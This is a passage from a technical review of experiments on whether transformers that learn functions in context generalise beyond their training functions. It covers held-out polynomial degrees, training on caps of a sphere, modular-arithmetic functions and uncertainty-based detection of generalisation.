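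In another experiment, the researchers trained on several fixed mixtures of the two parts, of the form

c × (cos θ + x sin θ)

where c varies and θ takes a few set values. At θ = 45°, for example, slope and intercept are always equal. The MSE on ordinary lines fell to 0.01, still about a thousand times that of the standard model. By a rough calculation, picking the best function from about six evenly spaced mixtures would do equally well, so the improvement is evidence of combination only if there were clearly fewer than six.

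Naim, Bolte and Asher also tested both models on a wider range of coefficients, where both had larger errors than the standard model. They warn against treating this as a failure to extrapolate, since neither model was accurate to begin with. The score on the original range is the relevant one for judging how the models handle new pairings.

### Polynomials of unseen degree

In 2025, Naim and Asher tested models on kinds of function missing from training. They trained a model on polynomials of degrees 1, 3 and 5 and tested it on degrees 2 and 4. They also trained a version with only attention layers. The table compares the MSE of these models with that of a model trained only on the degree being tested.

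| Test degree | Model | σ = 1 | σ = 3 | σ = 5 | σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Trained on degree 2 | 0.0 | 0.48 | 4.01 | 32.97 |
| 2 | Trained on 1, 3 and 5 | 0.0 | 0.35 | 3.31 | 28.95 |
| 2 | The same, attention only | 0.0 | 0.12 | 2.31 | 30.25 |
| 4 | Trained on degree 4 | 0.0 | 0.44 | 4.66 | 32.94 |
| 4 | Trained on 1, 3 and 5 | 0.0 | 0.49 | 4.90 | 33.92 |
| 4 | The same, attention only | 0.0 | 0.29 | 4.17 | 35.19 |

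The models did about as well on the degrees left out of their training as models that had trained on them, and sometimes better. Naim and Asher conclude that this training forces a model to generalise, and they take the result as evidence that the models rely on more than memory.

A quadratic is a cubic whose leading coefficient is zero. The training cubics had leading coefficients drawn from U(−1, 1), so about one in a hundred lay between −0.01 and 0.01. Given the number of steps, training included roughly 100,000 cubics that differed from a quadratic by at most 0.01 anywhere between −1 and 1. Likewise, every polynomial of degree 4 is a limiting case of degree 5. The degrees left out of training were therefore narrow special cases of the degrees included.

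The same objection applies to the exponential function, the sine and ln(1 + x), which a model trained on cubics predicted well between 0 and 1. On that interval, a cubic with ordinary coefficients stays within about 0.0005 of the exponential function.

Naim and Asher also swapped inputs and outputs in the prompt, so that the model had to find where a function equals zero. They counted an answer as correct if it was within 20 per cent of the true zero in at least 70 per cent of the batches. The model trained on polynomials of degrees 1, 3 and 5 solved all 20 test cases for each of the logarithm, exponential, sine, cosine and tangent. But it solved only 12 of 20 for lines, and the attention-only version solved none.

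Lines were surprisingly the hardest of these, even though both models had trained on them. The likely reason is that swapping inputs and outputs turns a line with slope a into one with slope 1/a, so a slope between −1 and 1 becomes one outside that range. Coefficients outside the familiar range seem to have caused more difficulty than unfamiliar types of function.

In the current version of the paper, Naim, Bolte and Asher are more cautious about the degrees left out of training. The model trained on one degree at a time, with about 167,000 steps each on degrees 1, 3 and 5. The result can therefore reflect forgetting as well as transfer, and the error on an earlier degree sometimes rose once training moved on to another. Separating the two effects would require training on all degrees together. Training only on degrees 1 and 9 helped with some of the degrees in between. Only degrees above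 the highest one in training really test an unseen form, and these remained difficult whatever the schedule.

### Training on part of a sphere

*When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* describes a cleaner way to hold out functions. The researchers used linear functions of 10 inputs whose weight vectors all have length 1, so each function is a point on a sphere. They chose one point as the pole and trained only on weight vectors within an angle φ of it, a region called a cap. A 90° cap covers half the sphere, and a 180° cap covers all of it. They trained 12 models, with φ from 15° to 180°, and tested each one on narrow bands at different angles from the pole.

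This design keeps the distribution of function values the same in training and testing. For standard normal inputs, w·x is also standard normal for every weight vector w of length 1, whatever its direction. Boundary values therefore can't explain a failure outside the cap, although they can explain a failure in a coefficient sweep.

With φ below about 120°, the models were accurate inside the cap and got worse outside it. At about 120° and above, they were about equally accurate on the entire sphere, even on weight vectors that pointed almost directly away from the pole. With label noise of variance 0.25, this change happened at about 135°.

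To locate the change, the researchers divided the spread of the errors across test angles by their mean and looked for a sharp drop in this ratio. A model that was equally inaccurate at every angle would also have a low ratio, so the errors must also be low, as they were in these models.

Function lookup cannot explain the results above 120°. At 175° from the pole, the nearest vector in a 120° cap is still 55° away, and its mean squared error is

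2 − 2cos 55° ≈ 0.85

compared with 1 for the zero predictor. The researchers note that a Bayesian who is certain that the weight vector lies in the cap could not do better than this nearest vector, so the transformer generalises because it fails to match the Bayesian optimum for its training data. Raventós and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about long lists of functions.

The models already outperformed this Bayesian predictor at smaller values of φ, but the comparison there is too easy. For a 45° cap, the nearest vector in the cap has an error of 3.3 at 175°, so predicting zero would give less than a third of that error.

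The claim that the models generalised from part of the sphere to the whole needs some caution, because in 10 dimensions nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to the equator, and a 120° cap covers 94 per cent of it. But the transition stayed near 120° in 3 dimensions, where the same cap covers only 75 per cent, so the angle seems to matter more than the share of functions held out. Models with 2, 3 and 10 layers also made the transition at about the same angle.

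The researchers don't explain why the transition comes at 120°. The models may learn that if every label in a prompt changes sign, the right prediction changes sign too. Once φ exceeds 90°, every held-out function is the negative of a training function, so a model that had learned this symmetry would need nothing else to predict held-out functions correctly. A 120° cap contains both a function and its negative when the function lies between 60° and 120° from the pole, and these pairs might be enough to teach the model the symmetry. One could test this by changing the sign of every label in training prompts and checking whether the predictions change sign.

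Some of what the narrow-cap models learned was specific to the cap. Early in training on a 45° cap, the model's loss followed that of a model given only the component of each input along the pole. It was apparently using the average training direction then, which it must have stored in its weights. After training, the narrow-cap models also outperformed least squares on short prompts from inside the cap, because information about the weight vector's approximate direction compensates for missing examples. With φ = 15°, the same information hurt performance on long prompts.

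The researchers then trained 480 models, combining caps with fixed lists of 4 to 2,048 training functions. Models trained on few functions failed on new ones even inside the cap. Models trained on more functions from a narrow cap, where the functions are all alike, succeeded inside the cap but failed on the far side of the sphere. Only models trained on many functions from a wide cap succeeded everywhere.

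Small nonlinear networks showed similar transitions, but the angle depended on how the researchers sampled the parameters. It was about 60° when all 12 parameters came from one sphere and about 135° when each layer's parameters came from a separate sphere.

These results seem to conflict with those of Hill and colleagues, whose transformers failed on weight vectors perpendicular to all those in training. The difference is that even a narrow cap contains some variation in every direction, whereas training vectors confined to a subspace have none in the directions perpendicular to it. Letey and colleagues analysed the subspace case for linear attention.

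### New pairs of coefficients in modular arithmetic

For lines and spheres, the experimenter has to make sure that held-out functions are far enough from stored ones. Modular arithmetic solves this problem, because no two functions are close. He, Doshi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to grok*, trained transformers on functions of the form

z = ax + by (mod 29)

where all numbers are whole numbers from 0 to 28 and results wrap around after 28. With a = 3 and b = 5, the inputs x = 2 and y = 3 give 6 + 15 = 21, while x = 4 and y = 6 give 12 + 30 = 42, which becomes 13. There are 29² = 841 pairs (a, b). The researchers trained on some of them and held out others. As usual, the model never sees a and b, only up to 32 examples of x, y and z.

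Any two of these functions agree on exactly 29 of the 841 possible inputs, or 3.4 per cent, so looking up the wrong function is no more accurate than guessing at random, however similar its coefficients. Range dependence isn't an issue either, since z always lies between 0 and 28.

The researchers also held out some input pairs (x, y), which let them distinguish four outcomes. In this table, success means at least 75 per cent accuracy, and all four kinds of model succeed on training functions with training inputs.

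| Outcome | Training functions, new inputs | New functions, training inputs | New functions, new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution memorisation | Failure | Failure | Failure |
| In-distribution generalisation | Success | Failure | Failure |
| Out-of-distribution memorisation | Failure | Success | Failure |
| Out-of-distribution generalisation | Success | Success | Success |

A model can thus work out a new function from the prompt but be unable to apply it to inputs that were missing from training. A test that uses new functions but only inputs seen in training would not detect this failure.

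Six-layer models generalised to new functions when trained on at least 256 functions, about 30 per cent of all pairs. Their performance on the training functions got worse at the same point. From this, He and colleagues infer that the model stopped matching the prompt to a memorised function and instead worked out the function by a general method. With exactly 256 training functions, generalisation to new functions improved and then faded with further training, much as it did in regression. Models needed at least two layers to generalise to new functions.

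It isn't entirely clear that the number of functions drives this transition. The researchers picked training pairs in rectangles, combining two values of a with two values of b, so that the model would have only one unfamiliar coefficient to work out at a time. If they chose the rectangles at random, 32 functions would leave about 56 per cent of the values of a out of training, while 256 functions would leave out about 1 per cent. Most pairs held out from a short list of training functions would therefore contain a value absent from training, and only long lists would test new pairings alone. Including every value of a and b in even the shortest list could separate the effect of the number of functions from that of missing values.

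He et al. identified two methods that the generalising models use. In ratio matching, if the query is a multiple of an earlier example, the model multiplies that example's answer by the same number. In the example above, (4, 6) is twice (2, 3), so the answer is 2 × 21 = 42, which is 13 modulo 29. This method doesn't require finding a and b. The other method, modular regression, adds multiples of several examples. For instance, adding (2, 3) → 21 and (1, 1) → 8 gives (3, 4) → 29, which is 0 modulo 29.

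Ratio matching works only when the prompt contains an example from the same group of multiples as the query. Apart from (0, 0), every input belongs to one of 30 such groups, so a random example helps with about one query in 30. Ten examples cover about 29 per cent of queries, and 31 cover about 65 per cent. Modular regression needs only two examples from different groups. The researchers compared the models' answers on all 841 inputs with those that ratio matching would give. With one example, the two-layer and four-layer models both succeeded only where ratio matching applies. With about ten, the four-layer model had switched to combining examples and was nearly perfect, while the two-layer model still relied mainly on ratio matching.

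This is stronger evidence than a low average error, because the pattern of correct and incorrect answers identifies the method. The model's internal activity is also consistent with that method. In the last layer of the four-layer model, the vectors for two inputs became similar when ax + by was the same for both, even though a and b were held out. The weights must still encode a good deal about multiplication and addition modulo 29, but this knowledge is common to all the functions.

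The researchers could get the models to learn only when every batch contained each training function equally often, with the same inputs for every function. The models needed more training functions for larger primes.

Qchohi and Rossi (2026), in *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization*, repeated the experiment with six-layer models and two methods of estimating uncertainty. They also found that models trained on 256 or 512 functions were highly accurate on new functions, as long as the inputs were familiar. The models succeeded on new functions with new inputs only with the longest lists, and this success depended on the method and on the share of inputs used in training.

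They also propose a test that needs no correct answers. The idea is to sample several plausible settings of the model's weights and compare the predictions. Epistemic uncertainty is the part of the uncertainty that comes from disagreement between them:

entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the individual predictions

If two settings each give a different answer with probability 1, the epistemic uncertainty is 1 bit. If both split their probability equally between the same two answers, it is 0. In the experiments, epistemic uncertainty fell sharply at 256 training functions, where generalisation to new functions appeared. Qchohi and Rossi suggest using such a drop to detect generalisation when correct answers are unavailable. But epistemic uncertainty also rose when they added wrong labels to the prompt, and it first rose and then fell as the prompt grew longer. A comparison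 between models would therefore have to keep the wrong labels and the prompt length constant.

Another approach is to look inside the network for a difference between stored and new functions. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, trained small transformers on sequences that each follow a hidden task. On tasks from training, the middle layers formed a weighted average of learned task vectors, directions in the network's internal space that each represent one task. This average is the internal counterpart of the memorising predictor. On new tasks, the activity lay in a nearly perpendicular subspace. If the same separation exists in transformers that learn lines, it could show whether a model represents a line from a gap as a blend of stored lines, even when the blend gives the right answer.
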